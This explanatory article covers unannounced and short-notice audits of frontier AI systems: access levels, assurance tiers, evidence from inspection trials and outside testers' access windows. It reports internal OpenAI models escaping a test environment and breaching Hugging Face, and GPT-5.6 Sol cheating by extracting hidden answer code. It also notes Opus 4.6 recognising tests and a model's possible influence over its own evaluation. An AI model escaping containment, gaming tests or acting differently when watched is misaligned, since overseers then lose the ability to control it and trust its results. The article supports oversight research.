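# Unannounced audits and short-notice testing of AI systems

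## What is an unannounced audit of an AI system?

An unannounced audit of an AI system is an outside check that the developer learns of only when it begins, or afterwards. Inspections of food factories, drug plants and nuclear sites are often unannounced, but outside tests of the most capable AI models mostly are not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test as taking place before a model's release, over a connection the developer provides, so the developer knows who is testing and when.

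An audit differs from an evaluation, though people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do. In an audit, someone from outside checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, and evaluations may supply part of the evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) has a similar definition, with "predetermined criteria" in place of the standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues are stricter in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), where an audit of a "frontier" system, one no more than a year behind the best in existence, must rest on deep access to information that the company does not publish. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) likewise treats privileged access, to premises or to records, as part of every third-party audit. Under this stricter definition, a tester who buys a subscription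 and types in questions has only run an evaluation. Under the broader definition, the same answers can become part of an audit once someone compares them with, for instance, the developer's own published rules on chemical weapons.

In a short-notice test, the developer learns of the test only hours or days ahead, too late to prepare the system for it. The test itself can still be long, since a tester can give two days' warning and then stay for a month. A test can also count as unannounced when the developer knows that one might come. In the spot checks that Charnock and colleagues describe, the developer knows that a review could fall within an agreed period, but not on which day.

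### What the developer does not know

An auditor can keep four things from a developer: the time of the test, the tester's identity, the test items and the scope. The auditor can withhold some of these and disclose others, though the word "unannounced" makes them sound like a single condition.

Most people take "unannounced" to mean that the developer doesn't know when the audit will happen. A developer that knows the date can curate its documents or coach its staff beforehand, so the auditor sees the company at its best.

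A tester hides its identity by using ordinary accounts, so that its questions look like any customer's. This usually hides the timing of the test too, because the developer sees the traffic but doesn't know that a test is under way. A tester can also hide the timing without hiding its identity, as when an inspector arrives without warning.

The items are the questions or tasks in the test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that a developer with information about the tests can change a model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Even in a test booked months ahead, an auditor can keep the questions secret until it asks them. After that, they are in the developer's logs, unless the test runs in an environment that the developer cannot observe, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

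An audit's scope is the set of systems, risks and parts of the company that the auditor will look at. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, sorts audits into five categories in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). These are evaluations of the AI system itself and audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. A developer that expects questions about chemistry can prepare for them, but preparing is harder when the auditor may instead ask who can copy the model's files.

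### One check, done three ways

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous chemical help, such as usable instructions for making a nerve agent. This involves three questions. The first is about capability, or whether the model can produce correct instructions if someone asks skilfully enough. The second is about tendency (researchers often say "propensity"), or what the model does when nobody steers it toward weapons, for example when a user asks only about pesticides. The third is about safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a released system from using or revealing some of its abilities. An auditor who sees a refusal can't tell from it alone whether the model lacks the ability, has the ability but declines because of its training, or never received the question because a filter blocked it.

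In a scheduled audit, the auditor and developer agree on a date some weeks ahead, and the developer sets up a special connection to the model. The developer may also provide a "helpful-only" variant, which has not been trained to refuse, and a switch that turns the filters off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count both as part of current best practice in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The auditor can then put the same chemistry question to the helpful-only variant with the filters off and to the finished product. If the variant gives a working recipe and the product refuses, the capability exists and the safeguard worked. If neither gives one, the model probably lacks the chemistry knowledge, or the auditor asked badly. The auditor cannot learn how the product behaved before the audit was booked. The developer had weeks to tighten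 its chemistry filters, and a good result may reflect those changes.

At 48 hours' notice, the developer can still open accounts and switch on the special connection, if it has one ready. It can also add a crude filter on chemical terms, so a clean result doesn't rule out a filter added the night before. Retraining a large model and checking the result is much harder in two days. The auditor therefore sees safeguards and records closer to their everyday state, including which chemistry questions the filters flagged last month and whether anybody read the flags. But the audit may be less thorough, because the auditor has to work without a helpful-only variant if none exists yet, and without a site visit if vetting visitors takes a week.

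An auditor that uses ordinary customer accounts gives the developer no notice. It buys a few subscriptions and mixes its test questions with harmless ones. This shows what a member of the public would get from the product that day, with every filter running. If the developer's monitoring detects the accounts and closes them, that is also a finding. But the auditor has no helpful-only variant and cannot turn off the filters, so it cannot tell whether the model lacks the chemistry knowledge or has it but doesn't reveal it. The auditor also has no access to logs.

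An unannounced audit may also get too few answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares it with a trial, where someone must decide what the court presumes and who carries the burden of proof. That decision affects how many questions an auditor needs to ask. If an auditor asks *n* independent questions of one kind and gets no dangerous answer, the highest rate of dangerous answers still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. After 30 questions with no dangerous answer, the rate could still be nearly 1 in 10, and after 300 it could be about 1 in 100. Thirty such answers are enough to pass a chatbot that everyone presumes safe, but a developer that has to show a rate below 1 in 100 needs ten times as many. Charnock and colleagues note that in tests on commercial products,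 limits on how fast a customer may send questions can make it impossible to ask that many.

### Black box, grey box, white box

The tester's level of access matters as much as how much the developer knows about the test. The standard terms for access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* defines them for AI. With black-box access, a tester can only write inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's inner workings. White-box access covers the whole system. The tester can examine the weights (numbers the model learned in training), the activations (numbers it computes while handling a particular input) and the gradients (which show how a small change would alter the result), and can also train the model further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, source code, training data and the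 results of internal tests.

Greater access to a chatbot can reveal behaviour that questioning alone may miss. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a particular dangerous answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, a black-box tester would have to ask a thousand times on average to see it once. A grey-box tester who can read the token probabilities can feed in that answer and calculate its chance directly. A white-box tester can also retrain the model on a small set of examples to see whether a dormant ability appears.

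The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are not firm. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* does not list further training among the grey-box techniques, but the access taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues classes training on the tester's own data as grey-box and only more elaborate kinds of training as white-box. The term "black-box" covers both a customer with a subscription and an invited tester who has a helpful-only variant and the filters turned off. According to the same taxonomy, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model as of January 2026.

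The deeper an auditor's access to an AI system, the harder it is to keep the audit a surprise. A customer account requires no preparation by the developer but gives the most limited access. Any deeper access requires the developer to do something first, such as prepare a connection, vet a visitor or hand over a supervised laptop, which warns the developer that an audit is coming.

### When a test can come

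Outsiders can reach an unreleased model only through its developer, because the model runs on machines the developer controls and has no outside customers among whom a tester could go unnoticed. The kind of surprise that is possible therefore depends on when in a model's life the test takes place.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine these because a troubling tendency can appear partway through training and no longer be visible by the final version. An auditor cannot do this covertly, but it can secretly pick a date and then request that day's checkpoint without warning. The developer's own tests tend to follow a more predictable timetable. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, under which the end of a training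 run may trigger tests.

Before release, the developer decides when the model is ready and gives the auditor access for a limited period, which was about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both sides therefore know when the testing will happen and who will do it. The auditor can still surprise the developer with its questions, and with the scope of the audit if the agreement leaves that open.

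Companies use some models internally for months before selling access to them, and never sell access to others, but these models can still do harm. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's internal models escaped the company's closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI to investigate, but even there they could not question the model involved. An auditor with a customer account could not have reached it either. For internal models, an unannounced audit means visiting the company without setting a date in advance, or demanding the logs of a randomly chosen day.

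After release, all four kinds of concealment become possible because anyone can open an account. An auditor can measure what an update changed by asking the same questions before and after it, but only if the auditor knows there was an update. Developers frequently adjust models, filters and surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Many of the changes that should prompt a new test are visible only inside the company, so the auditor may get no warning of them.

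### The AI Assurance Levels

Because audits differ so much in depth, readers of an audit report need to know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for this purpose.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that appear under standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
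| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access; internal records; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
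| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; short-notice and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and copies without safeguards | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 report on the chatbot could state that three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with nerve agents. It would contain almost no information about a second model that the company uses in its own laboratories. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say that AAL-3 is very difficult at present, and that AAL-4 is infeasible now but possible by late 2027 if large investments begin soon.

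Short-notice and unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4 because each level makes different assumptions about the company. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements, and at AAL-2 it still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. An auditor looking for honest mistakes has little need to arrive unexpectedly. At AAL-3 continuous monitoring serves much of the purpose of a surprise visit. AAL-4 is for a reader who believes that the company will cheat wherever it can, and it is modeled on the verification of arms-control treaties. Its inspections cover physical sites and staff, alongside tests on hardware samples for signs of tampering.

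Surprise testing is feasible today, although AAL-4 as a whole is not, mainly because it also requires hardware that can prove what it has computed and logs that nobody can alter undetected. An unannounced visit needs neither, and a test through customer accounts does not even need the developer's cooperation. Charnock and colleagues treat unannounced reviews as one of four options for timing an assessment inside a company. They expect such reviews to be difficult and costly to organise, and doubt that they add much where what is being examined is hard to manipulate in advance. In the chemical example, that doubt would apply more to the model's underlying knowledge, which a developer cannot easily remove in two days, than to its filters and records.

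## Does surprise change what inspectors find?

An organisation that expects an inspection can fix a problem permanently, behave better until the inspectors leave, or hide the problem. A hospital expecting a visit in June might hire a second pharmacist, put extra nurses on the wards for three days, or move expired drugs to a locked cupboard. All three would raise its score, but only the last two would make the score misleading about the care patients will get in July. Lasting improvements like the second pharmacist are a reason to announce inspections, because the warning alone can prompt them.

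The gap between announced and unannounced inspection scores may not show how a warning changed the result. Suppose a hospital's ordinary standard is *b*, and a warning adds *L* points of lasting improvement, *V* points of improvement for the visit only and *C* points of concealment. An unannounced inspection gives a score of about *b*, and an announced one gives *b* + *L* + *V* + *C*. A ten-point gap could therefore be entirely concealment or entirely lasting improvement. To tell these apart, inspectors have to measure again after the visit, when the true standard is *b* + *L*. If the gap is near zero, each effect is small, because none of them should be negative.

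### Three cases of concealment

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. Regulators ran that test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. The software checked readings such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls at full strength only when the readings matched the test. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on roads. An unannounced laboratory test would have missed it, because the software would still have recognized the test procedure.

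Uber used a program called Greyball to spot officials trying to book its cars in cities that had not authorised the service. The signs included repeatedly opening the app near a government office, or using a payment card from a police credit union. Tagged officials saw cars on the map that did not exist, while other customers nearby could get a ride. The *New York Times* exposed the practice in 2017. Uber replied that the program turned away people who broke its terms of service, including some who meant to harm drivers, but soon barred staff from using it against officials.

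In the third case, the company worked out which searches the regulators would run. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a public database of its advertisements, the Ad Library. According to internal documents that Reuters (2025) reviewed, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often used to find fraudulent advertisements, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results. After a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

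Meta's staff wrote that they wanted to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", and they later applied the method in other countries, including the United States, India and Brazil. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that this wasn't misleading, because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. Deleting scams does protect users, but the searches no longer gave a fair sample of what remained. If a platform carried 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' searches could reach 500, deleting those 500 would cut the regulators' count to zero but the actual number by only 5%.

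Volkswagen knew the test procedure, Uber recognised the testers and Meta predicted the questions, so none of them needed advance warning. A regulator that only kept its dates secret would have got the same misleading results.

### Trials that vary the warning

The best direct test of surprise is *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), which randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to an announced or an unannounced inspection. Every hospital received a date for a closing meeting with its management and had reason to expect the inspectors in the two days before it. The inspectors came then at eleven hospitals, but arrived about three months early at the other twelve. Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated each department they chose on 113 indicators, which produced 16,202 usable ratings.

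Hospitals that were warned of the inspection fully met the standard on 96.5% of ratings, compared with 96.0% for those that weren't. After adjustment, the unannounced group scored 0.6 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). There was also no significant difference on six standards critical to patient safety, and every hospital had a perfect score on two more.

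This result counts against the idea that surprise always exposes more faults. Ehlers and colleagues had expected shortfalls on 5% of ratings with a warning and 10% without, and the interval excludes a gap that large, but not a smaller one. The hospitals with a warning fell short on about 3.5% of ratings, so a gap of 2.5 points would still mean roughly 70% more faults. The sample was also less informative than planned, because ratings from the same hospital resembled one another more than the researchers had assumed. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of ratings per hospital (704) and *ρ* measures how alike ratings from the same hospital are. The researchers had assumed a *ρ* of 0.01 and found 0.11. The 16,202 ratings therefore carried about as much information as 200 independent ones, instead of the roughly 2,000 implied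 by the assumed *ρ*.

The hospitals in the trial also had little to lose from a poor result. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect accreditation, the official recognition that a hospital meets the standards. Managers who thought they knew the date therefore had no formal reason to prepare for it. The researchers considered whether some had deliberately done nothing, but could not confirm it. Denmark's normal inspections carried no formal penalties either, though the public could read the results online. The trial is good evidence that surprise adds little where failure has few consequences, but it didn't test what happens when an organisation could lose its licence.

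Evidence from other countries is mixed. In an Australian pilot that Ehlers and colleagues cite, more organisations would have failed the short-notice inspection than their previous one. The pilot did not randomise notice, so other changes between the two inspections could explain the difference. Studies of US hospitals after 2006, when their main accrediting body moved to unannounced visits, found no clear effect. Australia nevertheless made short-notice assessments mandatory for all hospitals after another trial in 2017. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, a protocol for a study of that policy, gives 48 hours as an example of the notice and points out that the Danish trial did not examine safety culture. Supporters of surprise inspections hope that hospitals will stay ready all year if a visit could come at any time, but a single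 unexpected visit can't test that.

Two trials outside hospitals varied predictability among people with a strong motive to avoid being caught. In Rajasthan, India, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, compared police stations that always put drunk-driving checkpoints at the best location with stations that rotated them among three. The sample covered 183 stations in 11 districts, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that Banerjee and Duflo helped to found. Night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by a quarter where checkpoints rotated, but neither changed significantly where they stayed in one place. The researchers also found evidence that drivers learned where the police were and changed their behaviour.

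Rotation surprised drivers, but it also put police on more roads. Finding a significant effect in one group and none in the other is also weaker evidence than comparing the two groups directly. But a trial in Chile had a similar result. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak audited vendors who were selling fish illegally and sent mystery shoppers to check on them every day. Audits on a predictable schedule worked less well because the vendors learned to exploit the gaps.

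These results are compatible with the Danish one. A drunk driver can avoid a penalty by taking another road, and a fish vendor can avoid one by clearing the stall for an hour. The Danish hospitals had no penalty to avoid, and correcting daily routines across many wards takes far more effort. Predictability seems to matter most when failing an inspection has serious consequences and evading it is easy.

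### Trials that vary inspection or the auditor's incentives

Several well-known studies of inspections provide little evidence about surprise, because they compare being inspected with not being inspected. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, in 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days of admission, 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks had died, against 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in inspection weeks, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from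 a few dozen to more than 500. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted difference was 0.38 points.

All these inspections were unannounced, so the study can't show what a warning would have changed. It does show that even a surprise visit may not reveal ordinary care, because staff change their behaviour once the inspectors arrive. Patients benefited during the visit, but the effect disappeared after the inspectors left. The researchers found no significant change in the rates of infections and other complications they checked. In *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, Miller reports their suggestion that staff become more vigilant in general when they know they are being watched. In the earlier formula, even a surprise inspection can therefore score somewhat above *b*. An inspector who stays unrecognised, like the mystery shoppers in Chile, avoids this effect.

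Inspections can also bring lasting improvement. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) added that the decline in injuries appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

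The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, so logged injuries can rise after a visit even when the workplace has become safer. An AI auditor who counts the incidents a developer records could see the same misleading rise.

A larger trial by the same three researchers found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces that were eligible for random selection by the federal safety regulator between 2001 and 2010. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the charity that funded the work, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% in the year of selection and the next three. The reduction was 4% among workplaces that inspectors actually visited. The result fell just short of statistical significance (*p*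 = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures calls it highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The California estimate may therefore be too high for inspections in general. US safety inspectors normally arrive without notice, so neither study had a comparison group that was warned.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed auditors' incentives. Factories there that could cause heavy pollution had to hire and pay an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The experiment randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a different system, in which the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements,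 usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the 20% rate, but the engineers' visits were unannounced. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. Under the new system, these false reports fell by 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut it most. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the rules rather than from choosing more honest auditors.

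Duflo and colleagues introduced surprise visits together with the other changes and say that the experiment cannot separate their effects. The visits also tested the auditor as much as the factory, because the engineers were checking whether the auditor had told the truth. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a second team that repeats a random share of an auditor's tests without warning. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, keeping the test date secret does not reduce the auditor's reasons to be lenient.

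### Short notice in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, uses both scheduled and surprise inspections. Under its standard agreement, inspectors normally give a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours at the most sensitive sites. They may also make some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice.

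At some plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA adds short-notice random inspections to a scheduled yearly count of all the material. Uranium arrives and leaves between the counts, so inspectors who came only on the scheduled date would never see most of it. The operator regularly sends the agency a record of what has arrived and what is ready to leave, before learning whether anyone will check it, and keeps the material on site for an agreed period. During an inspection, inspectors compare a sample of the material with the record. The operator can't change the record after sending it, so it has to keep the record accurate every day to be sure that a visit won't reveal a false entry.

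How much notice inspectors can give depends on how quickly someone could hide the evidence. At certain uranium enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. Nobody can easily rearrange a hall full of connected centrifuges in that time, so an inspection with two hours' notice reveals almost as much as one with none. The case for this system rests on physical limits and the logic of random sampling, not on trials like the Danish one.

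### What carries over to AI

The hospital and workplace studies apply most directly to the parts of an AI developer's work that depend on people and routines, such as reviewing alerts from a chemistry filter or controlling who can copy the model's files. A company can't build good habits in a day or two, so short notice may not change much, though staff may be more careful while the auditor is in the building. The Danish result suggests that surprise will also add little at AI developers if nothing depends on the audit's outcome. But a developer that could lose permission to sell its model has far more reason to prepare than those hospitals had.

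A hospital cannot rebuild a ward in ten minutes or run a better one for the inspector alone, but an AI developer can switch on a stricter filter within minutes, apply it to one account, and switch it off after the test. Uber did something similar when it showed a false map to chosen users. Two hours' notice works for centrifuges because nobody can hide them in that time, but a developer can add a filter within any practical notice period. A test is therefore reliable only if the developer does not know which questions come from the tester or cannot treat them differently.

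In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how few answers a company would have to change to pass an audit. They consider systems that give yes-or-no answers, and audits that check whether two groups of people get "yes" equally often. Suppose an auditor submits 400 loan applications, 200 from each group, and finds a gap in approval rates one percentage point above the permitted limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so changing two answers is enough to pass. In general, a company has to change at least (*d* − *ε*) × *n* answers, where *d* is the true gap, *ε* is the permitted gap and *n* is the number of applications from the smaller group.

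This calculation assumes a company that is willing to falsify any answer and knows which applications come from the auditor. It shows how easily such a company could cheat, but not how often companies do. Godinot and colleagues argue that official audits are usually declared or easy to detect, and they cite the Meta case as an example of what can follow. They propose another way to conceal a test, a protocol that hides which answers the auditor will use.

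Software can also change during an audit for unrelated reasons. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. A difference between two tests of a chatbot therefore does not prove that the developer reacted to the first one.

The speed of software also makes lasting repairs easier. Extra nurses cost a hospital money every day, but a developer that builds a better chemistry filter for an audit can often leave it on for everyone at little extra cost. It has more reason to relax the filter afterwards if it slows the product down or blocks too many harmless questions from students. An auditor can check whether the repair lasted by asking new questions of the same kind through an ordinary account a month later. If the answers are less safe than they were during the audit, the audit gave too favourable a picture.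 Otherwise, the warning probably led to a lasting repair.

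## How much notice and time do testers get today?

In pre-release tests today, the testers are mostly the ones who get short notice. The developer chooses the date, the checkpoint and the length of access. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of the model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the finished model on 5 February.

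Test results can depend on which training checkpoint is examined. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined an early version of the model. That version remarked less often than an older model that it was being tested. The rate rose again during the rest of training, so the institute's finding was out of date by the time the model was released to the public.

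Developers can also postpone a release to allow more testing. OpenAI slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra after deciding that the model might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). No outside tester in the cases below had the power to slow a launch.

### Published access windows

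Published figures on how much time outside testers get are scattered, mainly across testers' reports and system cards, the documents developers issue with new models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these figures. Miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 research them, then spot-checked and corrected the results, so the list may contain errors. But its entries for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card, and METR, which measures what models can do on their own, confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release.

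The table also includes tests by SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI.

| Release | Model | Tester | Published time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
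| Apr 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | miclchen |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Access four weeks before release | METR |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks of evaluation | miclchen |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release | miclchen |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
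| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of adversarial testing | miclchen |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release; length of access not given | Anthropic |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints | miclchen |

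Some figures for testing time count the days from first access to release, while others count the days a tester spent working. UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday and Anthropic released it the following Monday, which left at most five working days. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

Testing windows have not shrunk steadily. Outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, by miclchen's estimate, but METR had o1-preview for only six days that September. The *Financial Times* later reported that OpenAI had cut testers' time from weeks or months to a few days, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary source. The window for GPT-5 was then four weeks. Many developers don't publish how long testers had, so the table may not show what is typical.

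Information about later models is less complete. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI supplied for its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, but does not state how long access lasted. OpenAI describes internal and external attempts to get past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. UK AISI received no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

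### What a tester does in the window

A tester first connects its software to the new model and does trial runs. Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a crashed test machine, and the tester has to find and fix these faults. The tester then tries different prompts and tools to get the model to show its full ability, a step called elicitation. It repeats each task many times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Finally, people read the records of what the model did and decide what the scores mean.

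Some of this work takes about as long in a short test as in a long one. Suppose set-up and debugging take two days and writing up takes one. A window of 20 working days then leaves 17 for testing, a window of five leaves two, and a window of three leaves none. If the tester can complete 100 independent runs a day and never sees dangerous behaviour, the 3/*n* rule from the first section gives an upper limit on its rate of about 0.18% after 17 days of testing and 1.5% after two. Cutting the window from 20 days to five therefore makes the upper limit more than eight times higher.

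Testers can save time by reusing earlier work. UK AISI compared Opus 4.6 with two older Claude models, so it probably had much of its test ready when the three days began. Automated tests also fit short windows better than tests that rely on human judgement. In its week with Opus 4.6, CAISI ran the model on hundreds of cyber challenges and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

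When time is short, testers usually drop work specific to the new model first. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less mostly lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They also can't build custom scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Instead, they use shared prompts and public benchmarks, which tend to reveal only obvious problems.

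METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the final stage of analysis. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and it wanted to find the length at which the model would succeed half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR considers none of these figures robust. It does not attribute the problem to a lack of time, and more runs of the same tasks might only have produced more cheating. Tasks that are harder to cheat on might have helped, but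 they take time to write.

A trial that Anthropic ran for Opus 4.6 shows how a difference in schedule can look like a difference between models. Experts used the model to help write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical errors. Anthropic compared the results with those of two earlier trials:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
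| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The newest model came second, and the number of errors fell with each extra day. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the gap. The time limit applied to the people using the model, but a tester who gets three days with one model and eight with the next has the same problem comparing them.

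Developers' own staff are short of time too. Anthropic says it was under time pressure when it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing the model and to analyse the results. It warns that a model with harmful aims could use such access to influence its own test, but considers the risk small for Opus 4.6.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model often said it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's intentions without substantial new experiments. It expected these to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic said in a joint statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what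 its developers intend.

UK AISI did report results after its three working days. It found no signs in its set of tasks that Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research, but warned that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. It also found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two older models. This seems to conflict with what Apollo saw, but the two organisations used different tests and may have had different checkpoints.

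A short window therefore favours questions for which a tester already has a method. UK AISI could test whether the new model did worse than the old ones on existing tasks. Apollo's existing tests were no longer informative, and it needed time to develop others. A longer window might not have helped, since nobody knows whether the new experiments would have worked. But Apollo gave the expected development time as its reason for stopping, and the release went ahead without its assessment.

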